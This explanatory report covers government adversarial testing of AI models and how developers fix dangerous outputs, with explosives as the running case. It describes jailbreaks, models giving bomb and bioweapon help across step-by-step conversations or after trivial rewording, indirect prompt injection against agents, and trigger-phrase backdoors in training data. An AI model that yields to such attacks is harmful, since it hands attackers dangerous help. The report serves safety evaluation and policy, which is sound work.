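# Regulatory Testing of AI Models Against Hostile Data, and Required Fixes for Dangerous Outputs

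## How AI models are trained, guarded and changed

Regulatory testing of AI models against hostile data is a form of government oversight in which testers try to make a model fail. If it does, a regulator may be able to require the developer to fix it. Hostile data is input or training material prepared to make a model misbehave, such as a manipulative prompt, an altered document or a poisoned training example. Regulators worry most about answers that give dangerous help, such as working instructions for a bomb.

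The scheme has four steps. A tester finds that a model gives dangerous help, the finding reaches an authority, and the developer changes the system. Someone then tests the system again, because a developer's assurance that the problem is gone is weak evidence.

Governments and companies have already gone through these steps, both voluntarily and under compulsion. From May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI strengthened them and the institute attacked again. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this voluntary exercise produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of the automated filters.

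In June 2026, the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

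### From text to weights

The changes a developer can make to a language model depend on how it works. The model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) arranged in connected layers. A prompt goes in as numbers, each layer transforms them using its weights, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The model writes by picking one of these words or pieces, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

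Training starts with random weights and a huge collection of text. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) gives the example of "four score and seven", after which the most likely word is "years". The error for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

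A pre-trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations and preferred answers. People or other models rate its answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to favor those with high ratings. At the same stage, developers teach the model to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training. Refusal training needs far less data than pre-training, and it adjusts weights that already contain what the model learned from books and websites.

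Nobody writes down a list of facts when training a model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that deleting information from a model is therefore not like deleting data from a database, because nobody can cleanly locate one item in the weights and remove it.

Models store facts in a spread-out form that can be partly located, as *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) explains, and researchers have built tools that edit single facts. One of them, ROME, treats a weight matrix W as a lookup table in which a vector k, standing for the request, retrieves a vector v, standing for the fact. To change the fact, ROME adds a product of two vectors, abᵀ, to W so that k returns the new value. But W is also used for many other facts, and the edit shifts the output for any other input k′ by a(b·k′). This shift is zero only when b·k′ is zero,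 and ROME has no explicit mechanism to keep b·k′ at zero. *ALOE* (2026) lists documented failures of current editors: an edit disturbs other facts about the same subject, and it does not carry over to facts that the edited one implies.

A person's birthplace is a single fact, whereas bomb-making is a body of chemistry and engineering that a model can piece together from many documents, most of them harmless. Bogen and colleagues use the similar example of synthesising a toxic molecule. A developer can delete particular documents and train a new model without them, but the new model may still be able to produce something similar, since these models generalise beyond their training text.

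### One request, four places to intervene

A developer can try to stop a chat product from giving users instructions for making a bomb by changing the training data, the model's weights, the classifiers around the model, or the rules about who gets access.

The developer could first have intervened months earlier by removing documents about bomb-making from the training text, which is called data filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. A blocklist picked out suspect documents and a small classifier then examined them, using less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model. Most leading developers do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). If the filter caught enough, the model learned little about bomb-making and its answer will be vague or wrong. Explosives are probably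 harder to filter than specialist biology, though, because chemistry, mining and military history appear throughout ordinary text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that even for narrower topics, developers find it difficult to be sure they have caught every harmful document in datasets this large.

Access rules apply as soon as a person opens an account. A clause in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* forbids customers to use Anthropic's products to produce explosives or synthesise high-yield ones. Such a rule gives the developer grounds to close an account, though it doesn't stop anyone from typing the request. Developers also use access rules to give people with a legitimate need a version with looser safeguards, as Anthropic does for life scientists whose work it has verified.

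Next a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, reads the request and labels it as allowed or blocked. A plain request for bomb-making instructions should be an easy case. When the classifier blocks a request, some products return a refusal and others, such as Fable 5, send the request to a less capable model. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests (false positives) and sometimes allow harmful ones, and the developer has to choose which error it prefers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that most of them were harmless. Two months later it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it on new data produced from them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in the company's tests this cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. For explosives, false positives would come from quarry engineers,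 chemistry students and novelists.

If the classifier lets the request through, refusal training should make a refusal the most likely response, though the model may still have the knowledge needed to answer. The developer may also have tried unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it no longer has that knowledge or can't use it. If the model starts to answer anyway, a classifier can check the output, and staff can later search the records for suspicious patterns. Developers use several safeguards because they expect each one to fail sometimes.

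For a regulator, the important difference between these places is how quickly a fix can be made. Anthropic had a new classifier in service less than three weeks after the government's order. Filtering the data again means repeating pre-training, which takes months and is expensive. A regulator who wants a fix soon will therefore mostly get a classifier or a restriction on access, however strong the case for changing the model itself.

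### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, typically by putting a request in an unusual form that they do not detect. Rescorla argues that jailbreaks are hard to stop because people can phrase a request in endless ways, which makes it difficult to check against a policy, and because models respond unpredictably, even to the same prompt given twice. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

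Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful requests, so someone who had one for explosives could ask follow-up questions and expect answers.

Bengio and colleagues, using developers' figures for models released up to July 2025, found that attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time, and that this rate had been falling slowly. The success rate doesn't measure how much effort or risk an attack involves. By the end of the British institute's work with OpenAI, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. An ordinary user would probably have been banned before finding one, but OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers.

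### Models, products and open weights

People use "the model" to mean either a model itself or a product built with models. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Different products can also share one underlying model, as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was at first available only to a small group of trusted partners.

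A tester who gets a refusal from Fable 5 learns how the product behaves, but little about what the underlying model can do. To learn that, testers need a version with the safeguards off, and OpenAI gave the British institute variants with certain guardrails removed. An order to fix "the model" is ambiguous in the same way, because it could mean the weights or the safeguards around them. The repair that Anthropic describes from June 2026 was a new classifier, which sits outside the weights, and the government lifted its controls.

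All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on computers it controls. That is true of closed models, which customers reach only through the developer's interface. With open weights, the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. Whoever downloads them can leave out the classifiers, and the developer has no account to close. The only safeguards left are those in the training data and the weights, and users can alter the weights.

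Safeguards built into a model's weights do not hold up well once the weights are released. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that a pilot of a counter-terrorism benchmark found almost no guardrails on "abliterated" open-weight models, which are copies modified to remove refusals. Filtering the training data holds up better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it the hardest safeguard to remove after release, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also rate it as more resistant than unlearning.

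No one can recall a model once its weights are published. A regulator can order the developer to repair the next version, but that does not change the copies already on other people's machines. This limit matters because, on Rescorla's reading of the benchmarks, the best open-weight models have historically trailed the closed ones by only about six months to a year.

### Where the idea came from

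Researchers were studying hostile input well before chatbots. More than a decade ago, they found that small deliberate changes to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, could make an image classifier mislabel it. They named such pictures adversarial examples. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that there has been little progress on the problem since, whereas programmers can often fix an ordinary software flaw with a small change to the code.

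Orders to fix an AI model should account for that contrast, because one product can contain both sorts of flaw. In 2025 CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and combined them with an attack on the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI blocked it within one business day, but making an agent immune to hostile input is much harder, and nobody yet knows how to do it.

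Red teaming is the practice of attacking your own side to find its weaknesses. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the method to computers in the 1980s, with independent evaluators playing attackers against classified systems.

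AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" from computer security, and Majumdar and colleagues think they lost part of its original purpose. Red teaming began as a way to question a whole plan, preferably before anyone had carried it out, while AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a finished model. Majumdar and colleagues also warn that red teaming is only for show unless someone tracks the findings, makes the repairs and checks them. A legal duty to fix and retest models is one possible way to address that problem.

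Red teaming entered AI policy in 2023. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. In November 2023, governments met at an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in England and mandated the series that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Britain and the United States set up the safety institutes that are now AISI and CAISI. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says that OpenAI and Anthropic both made security improvements as a result of its tests. OpenAI worked with both institutes under voluntary agreements, so it could have declined the tests or made no changes in response to the findings.

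## What makes an answer harmful: the case of explosives chemistry

Before a regulator can order a fix, it has to define which answers count as failures. Explosives are a good test of any definition. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't help somebody build a bomb, so the topic avoids the disputes that arise when a government calls political content harmful. But the chemistry is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge has peaceful and violent uses. Mines and quarries use explosives, and chemistry students learn why some compounds explode partly so that they don't make one by accident.

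A regulator could call an answer harmful because giving it is illegal, because it is specific enough to act on, because it gives uplift, or because the person asking shows bad intent. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what other available sources give. As a formula, it is a difference between two probabilities:

U = P(success with the model and other sources) − P(success with the other sources alone)

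If the person would have succeeded anyway, or would fail either way, U is zero, however alarming the answer looks.

### Four requests

Suppose four people write to a chatbot. A student asks why some compounds are unstable. A mining engineer asks why part of a blast failed to go off and how to make the site safe. A newspaper reader asks for a summary of the reports on a bombing. The fourth asks for working instructions for making a bomb and gives no reason.

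| Request | Illegal to answer? | Specific enough to act on? | Uplift for an attacker? | Bad intent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook question | No | No | Almost none | None shown |
| Engineer's question | No | Yes | Some, if the asker is lying | None shown, but no proof of the job |
| News summary | No | Rarely | Very little | None shown |
| Working procedure | In the US, only if the giver intends or knows of a violent use | Yes | Depends on its accuracy and on what the asker could find alone | Suspicious, but unstated |

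The student's answer is general chemistry. A compound is unstable when its atoms can easily rearrange into products with much less energy, and it explodes when this happens very fast and releases hot gas. Nobody can build anything from that. Only intent could make the answer harmful, for instance if the student had just written about wanting to blow up a school. OpenAI's published rules follow this approach. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* quotes the company as saying that its models should refuse when the context points to illicit intent, even if the same information would be fine elsewhere. That is sensible for a chatbot, but intent is a weak definition of harm because it covers only people who reveal their plans.

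Specificity is an unreliable test of harm in the engineer's case, because the engineer needs a precise answer and a vague one could get somebody killed. An attacker whose device had failed might ask almost the same question, and the model can't check who is asking. The news summary is easier to judge, since newspapers have already printed what it contains. But if the reader keeps asking how the device worked, the conversation gradually turns into a request for a procedure.

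The criteria conflict most when a user asks for a procedure. A wrong procedure doesn't help the asker attack anyone, though it may injure the asker. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), Berkeley computer scientist Emma Pierson argues that if a model gives dangerous information its developer doesn't want it to give, the developer's controls are not good enough. Her argument is a reason to count even a wrong procedure as a failure. A regulator should therefore record separately whether a safeguard failed and how much the answer would have helped the asker. Evidence that a safeguard failed can justify an order to repair it, but a finding that the model is dangerous requires evidence of uplift.

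### Bomb-making instructions in law

The main American statute on sharing instructions for explosives, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), was passed by Congress in 1999. Under it, teaching someone to make or use an explosive, or distributing information about doing so, is a crime if the person sharing the information intends it to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient plans to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Without that intent or knowledge, sharing the same text is generally lawful. The US Department of Justice had warned Congress in a 1997 report that the First Amendment's protection of free speech would substantially limit any ban on spreading such information indiscriminately.

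Section 842(p) fits chatbots badly. A prosecutor can't charge a model, and the developer's staff usually know nothing about a conversation while it is happening. If a user announced a plan and a classifier flagged it, a court might have to decide whether the company "knew" about the plan. Sending a complete and correct procedure for making an explosive to an anonymous user who gave no reason would probably not violate the statute. Illegality is therefore a poor definition of a harmful answer, at least in the United States.

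The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148 restricts explosives precursors, the ingredients of homemade explosives, but does not forbid anyone to explain chemistry. It bars members of the public from buying or possessing certain substances above set concentrations without a licence, and it requires sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Directive 2017/541 requires member states to punish people who give instruction in making explosives for terrorism, but liability depends on what the instructor knows, as it does under the American statute. Under Regulation 2021/784, authorities can order online hosts to remove terrorist instructions within an hour. That law covers material that a service spreads to the public, so a private chat with a model probably falls outside it.

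Britain comes closer to judging the text itself. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 punishes people who collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless they have a reasonable excuse. But this puts the risk on the person who asks, not the company whose model answers.

### What investigators have established

Police can often show that a suspect asked a chatbot about explosives, but it is much harder to show that the answers changed what the suspect could do. Investigators have published little evidence that they did.

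On January 1, 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, US soldier Matthew Livelsberger, had shot himself just before the blast, which slightly injured seven people and did almost no damage to the hotel. The Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025) reports that police found he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and the law on fireworks. TRT World's *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast* notes that officials did not disclose ChatGPT's answers about explosives or firearms.

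A Review-Journal reporter later put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT and got detailed answers to 21 of them in less than eight minutes. ChatGPT refused only to say how to be sure of setting the explosive off. These results are decent evidence of what Livelsberger probably saw, although a model can answer the same question differently on another day. SAN's *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan attack* quotes OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

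The chatbot's part is even less clear in the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on May 17, 2025. The bomber, Guy Bartkus, died in the explosion. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites records from an AI chat application indicating that Bartkus researched powerful explosions in January. Prosecutors gave a much larger role to another man, Daniel Park. They alleged that Park shipped Bartkus large amounts of a precursor chemical and then stayed with him for two weeks, during which the two ran experiments in a garage. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that investigators also found handwritten explosive formulas at Park's home. Investigators could not conclusively establish what mixture the bomb contained,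 so it is hard to match the chatbot's answers to the device. On the prosecutors' account, a rule about precursors would have covered more of the conduct behind this attack than a rule about chatbot answers.

Later cases have a similar gap. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a finding by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. In November 2026, Pakistani investigators arrested a 17-year-old in Lahore who had allegedly asked Claude for help with a bomb to use against a college. An official said the tip came from the FBI and "Claude AI", according to Rediff's *Pakistan Arrests Teen For Alleged AI-Assisted Bomb Plot On School* (2026). The chat records were more clearly useful to the police than to the suspect, since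 the investigators found no explosives and had not established whether the plan had gone beyond online discussion.

*"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also describes interviews by Cambridge researchers with militants of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, which indicate that members use chatbots to make their explosive devices more powerful. The interviews are more direct evidence of uplift than a search history, but they rely on the militants' own accounts. Attackers clearly seek this help, but it is still unknown how often it has made an attack possible or more harmful.

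### The argument from published information

OpenAI's reply after Las Vegas relies on an argument that people have also made about libraries and the web:

1. The information is already in books and on websites.
2. If people can find it elsewhere, a model that withholds it does not reduce what they can do.
3. Withholding it has costs for engineers, students and others with harmless reasons to ask.
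4. A restriction with costs and no benefit is unjustified.
5. Therefore a model should not withhold published information.

Bomb-making manuals have circulated for decades, withholding information has real drawbacks, and few people would defend a restriction that does no good. But the claim that withholding makes no difference when the information exists elsewhere is doubtful. Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University who studies technology transitions, made this claim about the Las Vegas case, telling the Review-Journal that Livelsberger got nothing he couldn't have found in other ways. David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, said people could have asked the same question about public libraries decades ago. But he also noted that with a search engine, Livelsberger would have had to sort through results and read documents to find what he needed.

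A model saves reading time and selects among instructions, which helps a beginner who can't easily tell sound ones from bad. It also explains steps the reader doesn't follow and, most importantly, can correct errors. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) argues that a leading model may be able to explain why an attempt failed, which a manual can't do. Its example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The cult had money and motivation but often failed because the written protocols left out tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing.

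Klempner also proposes that each time the effort needed to advance a plot doubles, about half of the would-be attackers give up. If effort is multiplied by k, the share who carry on is (1/2)^(log₂ k), which equals 1/k. A model that halved the effort would therefore double the number of people who persist. He gives no data for this rule, and the true curve could be much flatter or steeper. Still, it shows how a model could increase the danger without revealing secret information.

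Measurements of uplift are scarce, and the best-known concern biology. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes a trial that Anthropic commissioned in spring 2025. Groups of eight to ten people without relevant scientific experience had two days to plan how to make or acquire a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and the other Claude Opus 4. Neither produced a plan that would clearly cause mass casualties, but the group with the model did better. The trial was small and used a model well behind today's, so it can't settle how much a current model helps with explosives.

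The argument from published information seems right for simple lookups, such as some of Livelsberger's questions about legal purchase limits. It is much weaker for diagnosis, where the person needs advice fitted to their own failed attempt, which nobody has published. A regulator would do better to ask what kind of help an answer gives than whether each fact in it is public.

### How harmless answers add up

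Most steps towards an attack have an innocent version. People buy chemicals, store them safely, repair circuits and look up when a building will be full. The danger comes from combining these steps, which a safeguard that judges one answer at a time cannot detect. If a safeguard blocks every answer whose uplift exceeds some limit t, a person who asks n questions can still collect a total uplift of up to n × t. The total may be higher if pieces that are useless alone become useful together.

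In February 2026, testers at Alice, the AI safety company where Klempner works, tested this on several leading models. They posed as a lone individual interested in biological weapons or explosives, using the models' default settings and ordinary conversation without technical jailbreaks. Chemists and biologists with doctoral-level expertise graded the outputs, counting an answer as a failure only if it was both highly unsafe and practical enough to act on. In one 54-page session, a model gave detailed help with dangerous biological material, from acquiring it to using it, in response to a series of requests that each seemed reasonable after the one before. In another session, a model refused a request about an explosive device, then complied after a trivial rewording.

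The grading was stricter than in most such tests, but Klempner gives no failure rate and doesn't say how many models were tested. His article therefore shows only that leading models can fail this way. He has a professional interest in the subject, since Alice's business is AI safety.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a larger exercise in secret in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators randomly assigned two to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards responded on all four, but each still supplied usable information within 12 hours of testing. FedScoop reports that experts confirmed the suggested explosives would detonate. One of the companies reviewed more than 300 of the prompts and found that about a third each had led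 to benign answers, refusals and safer alternatives. The investigators got the information they wanted even though these responses look like good behaviour when scored individually.

The models' contribution to the resulting plans is less certain. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance. Anthropic also objected that GAO had not compared the results with those of people working without a model, and so had not measured uplift. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Anthropic's objection is correct. The test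 shows that determined people can get past the safeguards of four major products, but it doesn't show that the models helped them more than a search engine would have.

Klempner proposes judging a whole conversation by whether a legitimate user would have any reason to follow its path. This seems right for testing, where the tester can provide the full record. In everyday use it would mean closer surveillance and probably more false positives. It also fails when somebody spreads the questions over several accounts or products.

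### What a failure rate counts

Journalists who test models usually report how often a model complied, and these figures are easy to misread. In 2025, NBC News used one simple jailbreak to ask several OpenAI models about homemade explosives and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The two open-weight models, oss-20b and oss-120b, gave clear instructions 243 times out of 250 (97.2%). The jailbreak worked 93% of the time on o4-mini and 49% on GPT-5-mini. GPT-5, then the main model in ChatGPT, refused all 20 times.

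Twenty refusals in a row are limited evidence that a model refuses reliably, because a model that failed to refuse 14% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing them (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). ChatGPT also switched users to GPT-5-mini once they reached a usage limit, so a person who kept asking could end up with that model's weaker safeguard.

NBC's 97.2% figure is good evidence that the safeguards failed but much weaker evidence of uplift. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Many individual steps looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and would probably not have worked as a complete set of instructions. Batalis did not review the explosives answers, which could be better or worse.

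CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition of failure. GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and tried ten chatbots. The 18 scenarios, run in November and December 2025, included school shootings and the bombing of synagogues. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. ChatGPT, for example, offered campus maps to a user who had asked about school violence. Campus maps provide no technical uplift, and most universities publish them, so this answer counts as a failure only because of the intent the user had shown. The 75% and NBC's 97.2% therefore measure different things, and a maximum failure rate would be arbitrary unless the regulator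 also chose a definition of failure.

### Where developers rank explosives

Google's usage policy, like Anthropic's, forbids help with bombs, under a general ban on outputs that enable dangerous activities. The companies' strongest precautions address other risks. OpenAI's model card for the two open-weight models lists the three capability categories the company tracks for severe risk: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. The list doesn't name explosives. NBC News reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all added safeguards in 2025 out of concern that their chatbots could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

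There is a reasonable case for ranking explosives below biological and nuclear weapons, based on the worst each could do. A bomb does its damage in one place, while a pathogen could spread to much of the world before anyone had a vaccine. Nuclear weapons could also kill far more people than a car bomb, although they need materials that a chatbot can't supply. But biological attacks have been rare, and ranking by worst case gives little weight to bombings, the kind of attack people most often attempt.

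The ranking also affects what counts as passing a test. OpenAI found that oss-120b did not reach its "High" threshold in any of the three tracked categories, and NBC's jailbreak then got instructions from it and a smaller related model almost every time. These findings are compatible because OpenAI measured capability and NBC measured refusal. If a law took its list of serious dangers from such a framework, a model that reliably explained how to build a car bomb could still pass.

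## What counts as testing against hostile data

In an adversarial test, the tester tries to make the model fail. NBC News ran a simple one when it tried to jailbreak oss-120b. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, similarly defines such testing as "adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities" and leaves it out of its guide to ordinary evaluations.

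People also use the word "testing" for checks that involve no attacker. An ordinary benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, often with its safeguards off. A paperwork audit examines whether the developer followed its own procedures, and monitoring after release looks for misuse by real users. A developer could use any of these to satisfy a law that requires only "testing", although they can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

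### One model, several verdicts

Cyberattacks show this better than explosives do, because a tester can run an attack program on an isolated computer and see whether it works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and the less guarded Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, as their predecessors Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. For one capability evaluation, Anthropic switched the safeguards off and had Mythos 5.1 try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. Mythos 5.1 clearly has the skill, though it would do worse against an ordinary user's computer because the test left out some of the browser's defences.

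Fable 5.1 looks very safe on a benchmark. Anthropic ran its classifiers on a set of harmful cyber requests, and the classifiers got the highest possible score.

The adversarial test is harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. It got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and decided that its policy allowed the individual requests in all 11. Someone who judges the answers in a conversation together might count some of the 11 as failures.

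A paperwork auditor would check whether Anthropic ran the tests it had promised, recorded the results and got the right approvals. A company with weak safeguards can pass such an audit if it documents them properly. Monitoring can reveal misuse that no tester imagined, but only after somebody has attempted it, so on release day it could provide no evidence about public use of Fable 5.1.

NIST (2025) found similar disagreements in a pilot study that compared a few fixed prompts with attacks by human testers on simple chatbots. On a scale where 10 is the highest risk, a travel planner scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts and 2.88 under attack. A meal planner scored lower under attack, at 3.39 compared with 6.30 on the fixed prompts. The exact scores mean little because the fixed sets held only five and eight prompts, but neither kind of test could have replaced the other.

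### Three routes for hostile data

The most familiar hostile data is a prompt. The attacker is the user, who is trying to get an answer that the developer's rules forbid. In principle, any test that sends prompts and grades the replies can detect this kind of attack.

Hostile data can also arrive in a document, email or web page that contains hidden instructions for the model. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and the victim is usually the user. Suppose an AI agent that orders explosives for a quarry company reads a web page with a hidden instruction to change the delivery address. The agent may never write a dangerous sentence, so a test that only grades chat answers would miss the problem. A tester has to give the agent its real tools, plant instructions in something it will read and check what it does. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on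 an outside benchmark for these attacks. That is encouraging, but the quarry's agent still needs its own test because it has its own tools and documents.

The third route is the training data, where an attacker can plant examples that teach the model to misbehave, perhaps only when a particular phrase appears. Prompting is a poor way to find this. If the phrase is three words in a fixed order, from a vocabulary of 10,000, a random guess has one chance in a trillion (10,000³) of hitting it. Adjusting prompts based on the model's responses doesn't help much either, since the model may behave normally until the whole phrase appears. It is better to examine the data and the records of where it came from, as Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to do, but a tester who has only a chat window can't do this.

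A law could specify which of these attacks a test must cover, using the terms in NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

### Fixed question banks

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a chatbot gives out bomb-making instructions. The cheapest method is a question bank, a set of hostile prompts written in advance, which needs no live attacker. A program sends the prompts through the ordinary product or its programming interface, and the main cost is computing time. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but warns that they can't meet every objective.

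Another model usually grades the tested model's answers. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) presents an automated test of 25 hostile conversations with a grader that was right 92% of the time. At that rate, about two of the 25 verdicts would be wrong. All nine recent models tested were vulnerable to some degree.

Grading errors don't simply cancel out. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the attack success rate that a tester should expect to see:

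observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of successful attacks that the grader counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, the grader has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, so the observed rate is 60%. On the second, it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the observed rate is 46%. The grader's errors account for the whole difference, which makes the second system look clearly safer than the first.

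When a model is well guarded, false alarms can far outnumber real failures. If no attack works and the false positive rate is 5%, the model still appears to fail 5% of the time. Experts in the relevant field should therefore check the attacks marked as successful before a regulator acts on them.

Some of the questions may also be unsuitable. If an explosives bank included the student's question about unstable compounds, the test would count an ordinary chemistry lesson as a dangerous answer. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten "harmful" political prompts in a published bank and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Banks also define harm differently. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), AdvBench counts an answer as harmful if it violates the model's own safety constraints,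 so what fails depends partly on the developer's rules.

A sound question bank is evidence of how often a system fails on those prompts, and is useful for comparing versions. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement on those attacks, but it doesn't establish how Astra handles different ones. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that current question banks are large enough to support claims of safety against frequent harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

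### Expert red teams

In an expert red team, people who know the subject or know how to attack models spend hours or weeks on one system. Their access varies widely. GAO's investigators used publicly available products, while Anthropic's chemistry and biology experts generally had a version with the safeguards removed, along with web search and research tools.

These experts graded Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 3 meant help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 required rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. They may have disagreed despite the written scale because they asked for different things or had different ideas of what counts as useful, so a regulator should see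 the individual scores as well as the average.

Chouldechova and colleagues call a successful expert attack an existence proof. If an expert gets a correct bomb-making procedure out of a chatbot and someone else can reproduce the result, the failure is real, whatever the success rate. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because it shows only that this red team failed with the time and access it had.

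A successful attack does not measure uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds that red-team reports, like GAO's, rarely compare their results with those of people working without the model.

### Automated search

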